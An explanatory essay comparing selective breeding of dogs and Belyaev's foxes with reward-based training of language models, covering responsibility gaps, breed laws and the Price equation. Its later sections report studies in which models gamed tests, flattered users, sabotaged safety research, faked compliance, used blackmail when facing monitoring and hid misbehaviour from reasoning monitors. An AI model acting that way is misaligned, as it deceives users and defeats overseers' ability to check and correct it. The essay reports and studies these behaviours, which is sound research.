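# Selective breeding, breed bans and responsibility for AI models whose dispositions nobody designed

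## What do dog breeding and AI training have in common?

Selective breeding means choosing which animals reproduce so that a wanted trait becomes more common. Dog breeders have used it to change how dogs behave and look, and for nearly all of that history they knew nothing about genes or the brain mechanisms behind temperament. Companies that build language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, similarly reward some outputs and discourage others until the model behaves roughly as they want, and they cannot fully explain what changed inside it. Both practices produce tendencies that nobody designed, some of which can do harm. Some governments have dealt with dangerous dogs by banning whole breeds. Lawmakers could likewise write rules for whole groups of AI models, or they could judge each model by what it does.

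### Dispositions, breeds and breed laws

A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way in certain circumstances. The usual example, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), is a glass that would shatter if someone struck it. The glass has that disposition even if nobody ever strikes it. Similarly, a dog that would bite a stranger who reached for its food has a disposition to bite, even if no stranger does so for years.

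The simplest philosophical analysis is that a thing has a disposition to do M in circumstances C if and only if it would do M in C. A glass in thick packing seems to be a counterexample, because it would survive a blow, yet most people would still call it fragile. Philosophers say that the packing "masks" the disposition. (Some reply that the wrapped glass has lost the simple disposition to break when struck, and keeps only a disposition to break when struck without packing.) A muzzle masks a dog's disposition to bite, and in much the same way, a filter that blocks a chatbot's harmful answers masks the model's disposition to give them. So a clean record is weaker evidence of a good temperament than it looks. "Aggressive", like "fragile", also leaves out the circumstances, and a dog that attacks other dogs may be gentle with children.

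A breed is a population of dogs bred to a written standard from recorded parents. Pongrácz and Dobos (2026), in *Dog Breeds for the Future*, list three things that distinguish breeds: ancestry (descent from a known and isolated group of founders), function (the work the dogs originally did) and appearance. Before the nineteenth century there were many herding dogs, guard dogs and hounds, but no closed pedigrees or strict standards of appearance. People mostly bred the dogs that did the job well. Victorian enthusiasts turned these working populations into breeds, and the main kennel organisations now recognise more than 400.

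Most dog breeds date from the nineteenth century, according to the genomic study *A Variant-Centric Analysis of Allele Sharing in Dogs and Wolves*, whereas the earliest remains that are certainly dogs are at least 13,500 to 15,000 years old (Tancredi and Cardinali, *Being a Dog*, 2023). People selected on behaviour long before anyone kept a pedigree, by killing overly aggressive animals, and from 1959 the geneticist Dmitri Belyaev repeated something like this process with farmed foxes. But the founders of most modern breeds selected mainly for looks, according to another genomic study, *Patagonian sheepdog*. Much of a modern breed's temperament is therefore probably left over from the work its ancestors did, or a by-product of selection for something else.

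A breed-specific law bans or restricts dogs because of their breed or type, whatever the individual dog has done. "Type" is a legal category based on appearance, not parentage. Britain's Dangerous Dogs Act 1991, for example, makes it an offence to keep a dog of the pit bull terrier type without an exemption. Such a law treats membership of a group as sufficient evidence of a disposition, and the keeper (whoever owns or has charge of the dog) cannot escape the law by pointing to the dog's good behaviour.

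### How developers train a language model

A language model takes in text and calculates, for every word or fragment of a word that might come next, how probable it is. Its behaviour depends on its weights, a huge set of numbers that fix how strongly its internal parts affect one another. Training is the process of adjusting those numbers. In outline it goes like this:

1. Developers collect and clean a vast body of text. A program hides what comes next in a passage, lets the model predict it, and then shifts the weights slightly so that the correct continuation would have received a higher probability. Repeated over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, this gives a "base model" that can continue almost any text but is not yet much of an assistant.
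2. Developers then train the base model further on examples of the kind of answer they want, such as clear replies to questions.
3. People judge the model's answers. Training makes answers like the ones they preferred more probable, and answers like the ones they disliked less so.
4. For tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics or computer code, the people can step aside. A program tests each answer and gives a reward if it is correct.

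Every stage of training after the first is called post-training, and uses examples, feedback or rewards to shape a language model's behaviour. Developers alternate between these methods and tests until they are satisfied with the results. The developer, which trains the model, is often a different company from the deployer, which puts it to use, for example as a customer-service assistant.

Nobody writes the finished model's habits as instructions. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, a model's internal features come from training, not hand-written code, and its inner workings remain "poorly understood". Steps 3 and 4 most resemble breeding. The model produces a range of answers, and whatever the high-scoring ones have in common becomes more frequent, just as the chosen parents' traits become more frequent in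 the next litter.

### What people choose and what they find out later

A breeder chooses the parents, the standard to breed towards, and which puppies to keep for the next round. A developer chooses the text, the examples, the instructions for the people who judge answers, the rewards, and when to stop training. These choices have a great deal of influence, but the breeder learns the puppies' temperament by watching them grow up, and the developer learns the model's dispositions by testing it or hearing from users.

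Dog breeding and AI training can both produce traits that nobody intended. Darwin remarked that someone who keeps selecting for one trait will almost certainly change others by accident. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) found the same effect in language models trained with rewards, in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case of this. OpenAI's staff had built a reward to make ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality more playful. After the launch of the model GPT-5.1, they found that ChatGPT was using the word "goblin" 175% more often, but they did not consider this important. Some months and several models later, the habit had grown, and a second investigation found that the Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin". When the staff compared answers to the same problems with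 and without "goblin" or "gremlin", the Nerdy reward tended to score the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets they checked.

So the goblins were an unintended result of a reward that people had chosen. The habit also spread beyond the Nerdy personality that produced it. As mentions of goblins rose under that personality, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it, and OpenAI thinks that some of the model's own goblin-filled answers then went into later training data. By the time OpenAI's staff found the cause, the next model, GPT-5.5, was already in training, and they had to add an instruction to reduce the mentions. This habit was harmless, but a harmful one could have developed and spread in the same way.

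Researchers who study the insides of models disagree about how far this ignorance goes and how long it will last. The interpretability team at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, long aimed to explain fully the mechanisms in a neural network. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team has moved towards work that should help with safety within about 18 months, partly because developers need to anticipate how training will shape a model's behaviour. Cammarata is more hopeful. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay presented as a working hypothesis, argues that most neurons, the small processing units inside a network, have one main job that a person can identify, and estimates that only about 2 to 4% of the units in one open model remain unexplained.

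Even if that is right, knowing what a neuron responds to is not enough to know why a given reward made a model flatter its users. But it would mean that developers can find out more of what they don't know than a Victorian dog breeder could, which affects what we can fairly expect of them.

### Who understood enough to answer for it?

When a car's brakes fail, investigators can look for an engineer who designed them badly or a mechanic who fitted them wrongly. When a dog or an AI model causes harm through a disposition that nobody designed, there is no such engineer to find. The breeder can say that the puppies' parents were friendly, and the developer can say that no one asked for the behaviour. Philosophers worry that this creates a "responsibility gap", where harm occurs but no one is connected to it in the way that would make them deserve the blame.

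In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed a test for when such a gap exists. Their main cases are self-driving cars and weapons that pick their own targets, but they meant the account to apply more widely. They set two necessary conditions for human control. The "tracking" condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of human beings. The "tracing" condition, which is the one that bears on breeders and developers, requires the system's behaviour to lead back to a person who understood it well enough to answer for it.

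The idea comes from cases like drunk driving. The driver may be too drunk to count as responsible when the crash happens, but they chose to drink while sober, knowing they would drive home and might crash. Responsibility for the crash traces back to that choice. If someone had secretly drugged the driver's tea, it would trace back to that person instead.

For machines, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require at least one human being, somewhere in the system's design or use, who understands, or is in a position to understand, both (a) what the system can do and what effects its use may have in the world, and (b) that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects. Suppose that programmers know a weapon's limits but regard its use as the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility for using it but overrate what it can do. Then no single person meets both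 conditions, although everyone meant well. The same could happen with a breeder who knows that a line of dogs is quick to bite and a buyer who doesn't, or with a developer and a deployer.

Breeders and developers should have little trouble with (b), because both know that people will come to them if things go wrong. (a) is harder because each knows roughly what the process produces but not how. A breeder can expect calm parents to have mostly calm puppies without knowing which genes are responsible. A developer can report how a model behaved in thousands of tests without being able to explain what in its weights makes it behave that way.

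How much this counts against them depends on what "understand" means. The drunk driver understands enough if he knows that drinking makes crashes likely, even if he doesn't know what alcohol does to nerve cells. By that standard, a breeder who mates two dogs with a history of biting also understands enough. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also say that the condition draws on an older requirement that a responsible person must properly understand and endorse the mechanism that leads to the action. If that means the inner mechanism, hardly anyone who has bred a dog or trained a large model would meet the requirement. The lenient reading seems better, since (a) refers to capabilities and effects and does not mention inner workings.

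It does not solve the problem, though. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven retell the case of an image classifier that appeared to have learned to tell wolves from huskies perfectly. It was detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures, and would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Anyone who had seen only its scores would have wrongly believed they knew what it could do. Past results support predictions only about similar circumstances, and predicting behaviour in other circumstances would require knowledge of the mechanism. Breeders and developers therefore seem to meet the tracing condition for the dispositions they selected or tested for, but much less clearly for the ones that came along unnoticed. The phrase "in a position to understand" narrows this gap somewhat, because someone who could have checked but didn't has no better excuse than someone who knew.

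Someone may still owe compensation even if the tracing condition is not met. Some legal duties to compensate require only that a person had a fairly simple kind of causal control over what happened, while criminal guilt usually requires knowledge or intention. So the first question, which concerns people, is who should answer for a disposition that nobody designed, and in what sense. That depends on what breeders, sellers, keepers, developers and deployers knew, could have found out and could have changed.

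Responsibility for harm is a separate question from whether a rule may treat a whole class alike, such as a breed of dog or every AI model trained with more than a certain amount of computation. The evidence that matters for such a rule is how well membership of the class predicts what an individual dog or model will do, and whether the rule reduces harm. A legislature could make keepers pay for every bite without banning any breed, or ban a breed while accepting that none of its breeders had done anything wrong.

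## How did breeders change temperaments they could not explain?

To breed calmer animals, a breeder needs some that are calmer than others, a way to identify them, and a temperament that offspring partly inherit. Dog breeders left few records of their methods, and the best evidence comes from the foxes Dmitri Belyaev began breeding in Siberia in 1959.

### The farm-fox experiment

Belyaev had lost his post at a Moscow fur-breeding laboratory in 1948 for defending orthodox genetics while Trofim Lysenko's anti-Darwinian doctrine dominated Soviet biology. He wanted to know why so many domestic animals share features that their wild relatives lack, such as white patches, floppy ears and curly tails. He guessed that people had selected early domestic animals for tameness and that the other changes followed from it. To test this, he set out to breed foxes for tameness alone. His colleague Lyudmila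 Trut described the experiment's first forty years in *Early Canid Domestication* (1999).

Belyaev began with 30 males and 100 vixens, mostly from a commercial fur farm in Estonia. According to Shilton, Breski and colleagues (2020), in *Human Social Evolution*, most of these foxes were fearful, aggressive or both when a person put a gloved hand into the cage. The experiment depended on the few that were calmer and more curious.

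The staff tested each pup every month from the age of one month until it was six or seven months old, and then gave it a grade. In each test, an experimenter held out food and tried to stroke the pup, once in a cage and once in an enclosure where it could go to the person or to another pup. Class III foxes fled, or bit when handled. Class II foxes put up with handling but showed no friendliness. Class I foxes wagged their tails and whined. By the sixth generation the staff had to add a higher grade, the "domesticated elite", for foxes that whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters as a dog would.

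Shilton and colleagues report that about the tamest tenth of the foxes in each generation became parents. Trut reports that in later years the staff bred from no more than 4 or 5% of the males and about 20% of the females. Nobody trained the foxes, and they met people only briefly, so that differences in friendliness would be inherited rather than learned.

The share of elite pups rose from 18% in the tenth generation to 35% in the twentieth, and to 70 to 80% after 30 to 35 generations. Elite pups snarled at one another as they competed for a handler's attention. Several foxes escaped from the farm, and all of them eventually came back.

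In 1970 the institute began breeding a second line of foxes for aggression. Fur farms normally get rid of their most aggressive animals, and the researchers wanted to keep this behaviour for study, as Johnson, Wittgenstein and colleagues (2015) explain in *Genotyping-By-Sequencing (GBS) Detects Genetic Structure and Confirms Behavioral QTL*. The institute chose parents by how close a person could get before the fox turned hostile and how fierce it then became. These foxes avoid people and are aggressive when someone approaches.

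To test whether pups learned their behavior from the mothers who raised them, the researchers gave pups from tame mothers to aggressive mothers, and pups from aggressive mothers to tame ones. The pups grew up to behave like their genetic parents, as Simpson (2020) recounts in *Fear and Foxes*, a teaching guide to the research. Trut's team also moved embryos between mothers. From this early work, they estimated that about 35% of the variation in how foxes defended themselves against the experimenter was genetic.

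The foxes' bodies changed too. After 12 generations, the tame line's resting level of corticosteroids, a group of stress hormones, was slightly more than half that of a control group, and after 28 to 30 generations it had halved again. The tame foxes' brains also had more serotonin, a chemical messenger that seems to restrain aggression. Ordinary farm pups begin to fear unfamiliar things at about six weeks, but the tame pups began at nine weeks or later, which gave them longer to get used to people. Belyaev and Trut chose which foxes to breed by how they reacted to a hand, and this changed the animals' hormones and brain chemistry even though neither was used in the selection.

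### The breeder's equation

Breeders can predict roughly how far such selection will move a population in one generation, using the breeder's equation:

R = h²S

S, the selection differential, is how far the chosen parents' average lies above the average of their whole generation. R, the response, is how far their offspring's average lies above that same starting point. h² is the heritability, the share of the variation in a trait, within a given population, that goes with genetic differences. (Strictly, the equation counts only genetic effects that add up from parent to offspring. An effect that depends on a lucky combination of genes mostly disappears when the parents' genes are reshuffled.)

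Suppose that tameness follows a bell curve. The usual measure of spread is the standard deviation, and about two thirds of the animals lie within one standard deviation of the average. The tamest tenth of such a population averages about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. If the heritability is 0.3, a figure chosen for illustration, then

R = 0.3 × 1.75 ≈ 0.53

so the next generation is on average about half a standard deviation tamer. The pups are less exceptional than their parents because much of what made the parents stand out, such as their upbringing or a good day at the test, does not pass to the next generation.

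Trut's own figures lead to a similar result. On a bell curve, the top 4 or 5% of males average about 2.1 standard deviations above the mean, and the top 20% of females about 1.4. Every pup has one parent of each sex, so the selection differential, S, is the average of the two, again about 1.75. With a heritability of 0.35, the response is about 0.61 standard deviations per generation.

At 0.53 standard deviations per generation, ten generations would move the average by more than five standard deviations, and the typical fox would be tamer than almost any founder. The real foxes seem to have changed more slowly, at least later on. If the elite are the foxes above a fixed point on a bell curve of constant width, the rise in their share from 18% to 35% corresponds to a shift of only about 0.53 standard deviations. By that rough measure, the line took ten generations to move as far as the equation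 predicts for one. Several things probably slowed the change. The staff sorted foxes into a few broad classes, so they could not pick out exactly the tamest ones. They also brought in some foxes from commercial farms to limit inbreeding, which would have pulled the average back. And heritability can fall as selection uses up the genetic variation, which is one reason the equation predicts the next generation much better than the twentieth.

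No term in it refers to any particular gene. A breeder can measure S directly and can estimate h² from how closely offspring resemble their parents. If parents who score 2 points above average have pups who score 0.6 above, the heritability is about 0.3, whatever the genes are and whatever they do in the brain. (The equation follows from a more general one, the Price equation, which is not limited to animals.)

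### Changes that nobody selected

The breeder's equation covers only the trait that the breeder measures, but selecting for that trait can also change traits that nobody selected for. This is called a correlated response. It can happen when one gene affects both traits, or when the genes for the two traits lie so close together on a chromosome that offspring usually inherit both.

Even a weak genetic link between two traits can matter over time. Suppose that both traits have a heritability of 0.3 and that their genetic correlation is 0.2, where 0 means no link and 1 means that the same genetic differences drive both. Breeding only from the top tenth for one trait shifts that trait by about 0.53 standard deviations per generation, and the other by 0.2 × 0.53, or about a tenth of a standard deviation. A breeder looking at one litter would never notice the second shift, but after ten generations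 it would be about one standard deviation.

Darwin could not explain the accidental changes he had noted, and in *On the Origin of Species* he attributed them to the "mysterious laws of correlation".

Belyaev's foxes became the standard example of how selecting for tameness can also change the body. White patches, often a star on the face, appeared in the eighth to tenth generations, followed by floppy ears and curled tails. After 15 to 20 generations, some foxes had shorter legs and tails. Belyaev thought the genes behind tameness also help control hormones and the nervous system, and through them the timing of an embryo's development, so selecting for tameness could disturb many parts of the body at once. Trut and a colleague found a developmental delay behind the white star. In foxes with the gene responsible, the cells that will become pigment cells reach parts of the skin about two days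 late, and many may die, leaving white fur.

*The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) shows that the traits supposedly produced by Belyaev's selection for tameness existed before it began. ("Domestication syndrome" is the usual name for the set of traits that domestic animals are supposed to share.) His foxes descended from animals that Canadians had bred on Prince Edward Island since the 1880s. In 1928 a fur-trade promoter supplied 65 pairs to start the Russian industry, and in all 24 foxes that geneticists tested from the experiment, the DNA that passes down the female line was Canadian. The Canadian breeders had deliberately selected for white markings. Their foxes sometimes had floppy ears, and some were remarkably friendly.

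Selection could still have made these traits more common, and for some it did. White patches occurred in 12% of the selected foxes and 1% of the unselected ones, and curled tails in 9% and 1%. But ears that stayed floppy past three weeks were about equally rare in both groups, at 0.23% and 0.17%. The curled tails may just show a fox's mood, since foxes raise their tails when excited.

Chance could explain the white patches. In a small population, luck in which animals have pups can make a gene much more common within a few dozen generations. Johnson and colleagues put the effective size of the tame line at about 80, meaning it loses genetic variety as fast as an idealised population of 80 breeding animals would. Lord and colleagues also found no data showing that the tamest individuals within the line were the most likely to have spots, as they should be if the two traits go together. *Exploring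 the Domestication Syndrome Hypothesis in Dogs* found that pigmentation did not predict levels of the stress hormone cortisol in pet dogs.

The aggressive line also complicates Belyaev's explanation, because it developed white spots too. Shilton and colleagues suggest that selecting for either tameness or aggression may have altered the same developmental pathway. That is possible, but then the spots came from selection on behaviour in general, not from selection for tameness in particular.

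Belyaev's account still has defenders. One reply to Lord and colleagues is that signs of domestication in the founders do not prove that domestication syndrome does not exist. *The domestication of the larynx* points out that researchers repeated the experiment with wild-caught rats and again saw changes in physiology and brain chemistry that they had not selected for. The foxes' hormones seem a better example of a correlated response than their ears, although low stress hormones may be part of what makes a fox tame rather than a separate trait.

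Gleeson and Wilson (2023), in *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome*, accept that domestic animals have changed in similar ways but doubt that tameness is the reason. They argue that under human control, males no longer have to attract females or fight off rivals as they did in the wild, while females have a different food supply, fewer predators and more stress as mothers. These conditions affect which animals leave offspring. In their view, many species changed in similar ways because their conditions did, without any genetic link to tameness.

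Many of the side effects of domestication may have come from selection that keepers did not know they were applying. A breeder could therefore get an unplanned trait even if it has no genetic connection with the planned one, because cages, food and mating arrangements also favour some animals over others.

The main result, that selection changed behaviour, still holds, and Lord and colleagues accept that the tame foxes differ from unselected ones in heritable ways. Chance is a poor explanation for two lines moving in opposite directions, each the way its breeders chose, though it might have made a single line friendlier. Kukekova (2012), a geneticist who studies the foxes, notes that after more than a century in captivity, farm foxes mostly still met people with fear and aggression. They became reliably tame only when breeders selected them for tameness.

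The foxes' Canadian history does change the explanation for how quickly they became tame. Belyaev's team started with farm foxes rather than wild ones. A few were already fairly calm, and in ten generations the team made that disposition common. Similarly, dogs bred for nervousness changed within three generations in a study that began with nervous dogs. When Belyaev tried wild river otters, few of them bred in captivity and the work stopped. So selection can change a temperament quickly, but only if the population already contains the variation.

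### The search for the genes

Belyaev died in 1985 without knowing which genes had made his foxes tame. Johnson and colleagues published a search for those genes in 2015, when the tame and aggressive lines had been bred separately for more than 40 generations. They compared DNA from 20 tame and 20 aggressive foxes at about 48,000 points where a single letter of the genetic code can vary. At 68 of these points, on 12 of the fox's 17 pairs of chromosomes, the two lines differed by more than would be expected from sampling chance, according to their statistical test.

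Those 68 points are markers that show roughly where to look. Some may lie near genes that the selection favoured, while others may differ between the lines only because of genetic drift. Three of the 68 fell in a stretch of chromosome 14 that earlier work had linked to behaviour, which makes that region a better candidate than most.

Later work singled out a gene, SorCS1. The foxes that keep seeking attention until the end of a test have a version of it that the aggressive line lacks, according to the University of Illinois, where Kukekova works. But she cautioned that "tameness isn't associated with a single gene".

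Researchers also looked for a cause in the foxes' hormones, and Simpson describes how hard it was to find one. Tame foxes have less ACTH, the hormone that prompts the adrenal glands to release stress hormones, in their blood. The obvious candidate was the gene for the protein from which the body makes ACTH, but it was equally active in the tame and aggressive lines. In the pituitary, the gland that releases ACTH, 346 other genes differed in activity, with 191 more active in the aggressive foxes and 155 in the tame ones. A study of the hypothalamus, a nearby part of the brain that helps control the pituitary, then found a different set of candidate genes.

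In rats selected for tameness or aggression over 64 generations, the four strongest candidate genes did not overlap with those from the foxes. Many different genetic variants may make an animal tame, in which case breeders who select on behaviour get whichever ones their stock happens to contain. Two breeders could apply the same test and produce equally friendly animals through different genetic changes.

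Sixty-seven years after Belyaev chose his first foxes, researchers are still finding basic differences between the lines. *Cornell study finds fewer aggression-linked neurons in tame foxes* (2026), a news report from November, describes a comparison of nine fox brains. The tame foxes had fewer of a type of receptor neuron linked to aggression, and the researchers do not yet know how selective breeding produced that difference.

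## Does training a model shape dispositions in the same way?

Reward-based training, like Belyaev's fox breeding, selects by results. But it selects among one model's answers, whereas a breeder has to accept or reject whole animals. Training can also spread traits that the high-scoring answers happen to share. Soubki and colleagues use the term "trait hitchhiking" for the rise or fall, during reward-based training, of a trait that the reward does not target. They describe it with an equation that George Price published in 1970 to track gene frequencies under natural selection.

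### The Price equation

Suppose a model has four possible answers to a question and gives each 25% of the time. Three are correct, and two of those also flatter the user. The reward depends only on correctness. After one training step, the model gives each correct answer 30% of the time and the wrong one 10% of the time.

| Answer | Correct? | Flattery score (s) | Probability before | Probability after | Growth factor (g) |
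|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 1 | 25% | 30% | 1.2 |
| B | Yes | 1 | 25% | 30% | 1.2 |
| C | Yes | 0 | 25% | 30% | 1.2 |
| D | No | 0 | 25% | 10% | 0.4 |

Before the training step, half of the model's answers were flattering. Afterwards, 60% were, although the reward did not depend on flattery. The step lowered the probability of the wrong answer, which happened not to be flattering, and the flattering answers gained part of that lost probability.

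The general rule needs two quantities for each answer. The trait score, s, is how much of the trait the answer has. The growth factor, g, is the answer's new probability divided by its old one. If p is the old probability, the average level of the trait is T = Σps, which means multiplying each answer's score by its probability and adding up the results. After the step, each probability is pg, and each score may itself have changed by some amount Δs, so the new average is Σpg(s + Δs). Subtracting the old average gives

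ΔT = Σpgs − Σps + Σpg·Δs

Probabilities add up to 1 both before and after the step, so the average growth factor is exactly 1. That makes Σpgs − Σps the covariance of g and s, which is positive when answers with more of the trait tend to gain probability. The result is the Price equation:

ΔT = Cov(g, s) + E(g·Δs)

E is an average over the old probabilities. The change in the average trait equals the covariance of the reweighting with the trait, plus the average change in the trait itself. In the example, the average of g × s is (1.2 + 1.2 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.6, and the product of the separate averages is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. The covariance is therefore 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, which accounts for the whole ten-point rise.

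Soubki and colleagues call the covariance the selection term and the remainder the transmission term. The transmission term is zero in the example because a flattering sentence is equally flattering whichever version of the model writes it. It may not be zero for a trait measured inside the model, because an update can change how the model processes the same sentence.

For animals, transmission matters a great deal. For Belyaev's foxes, g is a fox's number of pups divided by the average number, and the covariance is the selection differential S from the breeder's equation. The transmission term is the pups' fall back towards the average, which is −(1 − h²)S under that equation's assumptions. The two terms add up to h²S. With the earlier figures, the parents' lead is 1.75 standard deviations, of which the pups lose about 1.22 and keep 0.53. A model's answers don't fall back towards the average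 like this.

### Rewarding nothing but correct answers

Soubki and colleagues began with an artificial case small enough to calculate exactly, with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. They gave each answer a hidden quality, which alone set its chance of a reward, and a trait it either had or lacked. They kept the rewards the same and varied how strongly the trait correlated with quality. Over 2,000 updates, the trait spread when it was more common among the good answers and declined when it was more common among the bad ones. A trait that no answer had at the start could not spread, just as breeders cannot select for a temperament that none of their animals has.

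Next they trained a real language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, with only about half a billion weights. Each question was an arithmetic problem such as (36 + 22) × 6 with four options, and the prompt included a hint, for example that the user's guess was B. The model received a reward of 1 for the correct option and 0 for anything else, whatever the hint. In different versions of the training, the hints were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, and another version had no hints. They ran each version three times, using 1,600 questions and 12,800 answers per run.

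To measure how far the model deferred to the user, the researchers asked it 512 more questions, each in two versions with hints naming different wrong options. The score was how much more often the model chose a wrong option when the hint named it than when the hint named the other one. This difference is 0 for a model that ignores hints and 1 for one that always copies them.

The models trained with hints that were right at least half the time ended up following nearly every wrong hint. Those trained with hints that were right 10% or 25% of the time, or with no hints, finished with scores near 0. The likely reason is that, with four options, a hint that is right 25% of the time is no better than a blind guess, while copying one that is right half the time doubles the chance of a reward for a model that can't yet do the sum.

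But this also makes the experiment a less pure case of hitchhiking than the artificial one, where the trait did nothing to earn the reward. Here, deferring to the user was a way of earning it. It is as if a breeder judged tameness by whether a fox would take food from the hand, and ended up with greedy foxes. Soubki and colleagues' introductory example of hitchhiking, the long-tailed widowbird, has the same problem. They present the male's half-metre tail feathers as accompanying reproductive success without causing it. Yet in the study they cite, males with extra feathers glued on mated more than others, so a long tail does seem to increase success, because females prefer it.

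The last experiment followed traits inside a larger model, Qwen3.5-2B-Base, which the researchers rewarded for correct answers to school arithmetic problems. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, and obtained 32,768 features. Before training, they picked 15: the five most closely associated with correct answers, the five most closely associated with wrong ones, and five unrelated to either. Over 20 updates, the first group generally became more active and the second less active, while the unrelated features changed little. Across three runs, the changes calculated from the Price equation had a correlation of 0.98 with the changes measured directly.

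### Why a correlation of 0.98 proves little

The Price equation follows from the definitions of an average and a growth factor, so it is true of any population whose members become more or less common, whether they are foxes or a model's answers. If Soubki and colleagues had changed the model's weights at random, the growth factors would have been different, but the two sides of the equation would still have been equal. They also calculated the covariance from the probabilities that the updated model gave to each answer, so the "prediction" already contained the outcome. The 0.98 shows that they sampled enough answers to estimate both sides well, and that freezing the network's layers up to the one where they measured the features held the transmission term at zero. It would have been just as high if training had nothing else in common with breeding.

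The better evidence is that traits moved in the direction of their link with the reward. In the artificial case, the researchers changed only that link, and the trait's path changed with it. In the hint experiment, they changed only how reliable the hints were. The internal features are weaker evidence, because there were only 15 and the researchers had picked ten of them for their strong links with right or wrong answers. Those links indicated which way a feature would move but not how far. The features also levelled off after three to five updates, while the model's arithmetic kept improving.

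Soubki and colleagues describe the equation as an "accounting mechanism" and say that it does not forecast how training will go. The breeder's equation gives breeders a forecast before any pups are born, but developers have no comparable formula. They would need further assumptions about how the model's probabilities change from one step to the next, and nobody has yet supplied ones that work. Developers can still check, before training starts, which traits are more common in the answers that would score well, which gives them a list of traits to watch.

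If an unwanted trait starts to rise, Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty for it from the reward. This only helps with traits that someone has thought to measure, and it can go wrong. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers penalised models for misbehaviour that showed in their written reasoning. Under strong enough pressure, the models kept misbehaving but learned to conceal it.

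### Flattery in GPT-4o

Something similar has happened to a commercial chatbot, though it is very different from a half-billion-weight model that copies hints. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. According to the company's first statement on the matter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the changes were meant to make the model's default personality feel more intuitive. Instead the model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

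OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial separately. One added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT users. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. This early assessment didn't come from an experiment that removed one change at a time, so it doesn't show how much of the flattery was due to the new reward.

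Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that training compresses the many things people want from an answer, such as truth, tact and safety, into a single score. Traits that are easy to produce and tend to go with a high score, such as length or deference, survive the compression as what they call "survivor features", and training then amplifies them.

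The way OpenAI missed the problem also has a parallel in breeding. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured flattery, and it relied on the favourable results. A breeder who grades pups only on how they behave with a familiar handler learns nothing about how they treat strangers.

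### From cheating on tests to wider misconduct

Reward hacking means getting a reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, for instance by making a program quit before its tests can run. The best-known study of its side effects is *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025). According to the summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), models that learned to cheat on coding tasks also began to sabotage safety research, reason about harmful goals and fake compliance with their training.

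Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3, an openly available model with 70 billion weights. They collected 103 programming problems, made the tests incorrect so that the way to pass was to cheat, and explained in the prompt how to do it. Then they looked for misconduct unrelated to programming. In one test, an automated auditor tried 101 scenarios. In another, the model learned that its operators were about to install a system to monitor it, and had information it could use for blackmail. In a third, it was a trading assistant that could gain influence by framing a human colleague. Models that had learned to cheat behaved clearly worse on these tests as training went on, but models that never learned to cheat did not.

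None of the rewarded programs contained any blackmail, so the training must have changed weights that also affect what the model does in quite different situations. The closest parallel in animals is a gene that influences two traits. In the example with four answers, by contrast, flattery spread because the rewarded answers themselves were flattering.

In a model, though, the link between two traits depends partly on the text it was trained on. Jose and Stastny think that a model learns from ordinary text to associate cheating with bad character, so training it to cheat tends to bring out other bad traits too. They tested this by adding a line to the training prompt that described cheating as acceptable in this case. The model still cheated, but on the other tests it behaved much like models that had never learned to cheat. Golechha and colleagues tried the same remedy on other models and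 found no measurable benefit. Breeders have no equivalent remedy, because explaining a test to a fox doesn't change which genes its pups inherit.

Jose and Stastny also tried to break the association in advance. They trained the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented cheating as a useful way for developers to find flaws, and afterwards it described cheating favourably, even under hostile questioning. Yet once it had learned to cheat, it behaved worse than the models that had not been trained on the documents, with combined misconduct scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five. They did succeed in creating a new association by training a model on about 19,000 documents that linked cheating with judging actions by their consequences. After learning to cheat, that model judged actions by their consequences more often when answering moral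 questions.

So a developer can sometimes make two unrelated traits increase together, which a breeder cannot do on demand, but separating two traits that already occur together seems harder. A model's stated opinions also appear to be a poor guide to how later training will change it. Jose and Stastny used only one model and one set of tasks, and they think a larger or better-designed set of documents might work.

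How far cheating spreads also varies between models. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a version of OpenAI's o3-mini that learned to cheat on coding tests but scored 0% on the study's main test of misconduct. It did become more deceptive about its use of tools as training continued, while a comparison model became less deceptive. A developer who ran only the main test would have concluded that the cheating had not led to harmful behavior elsewhere.

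### Where the two processes differ

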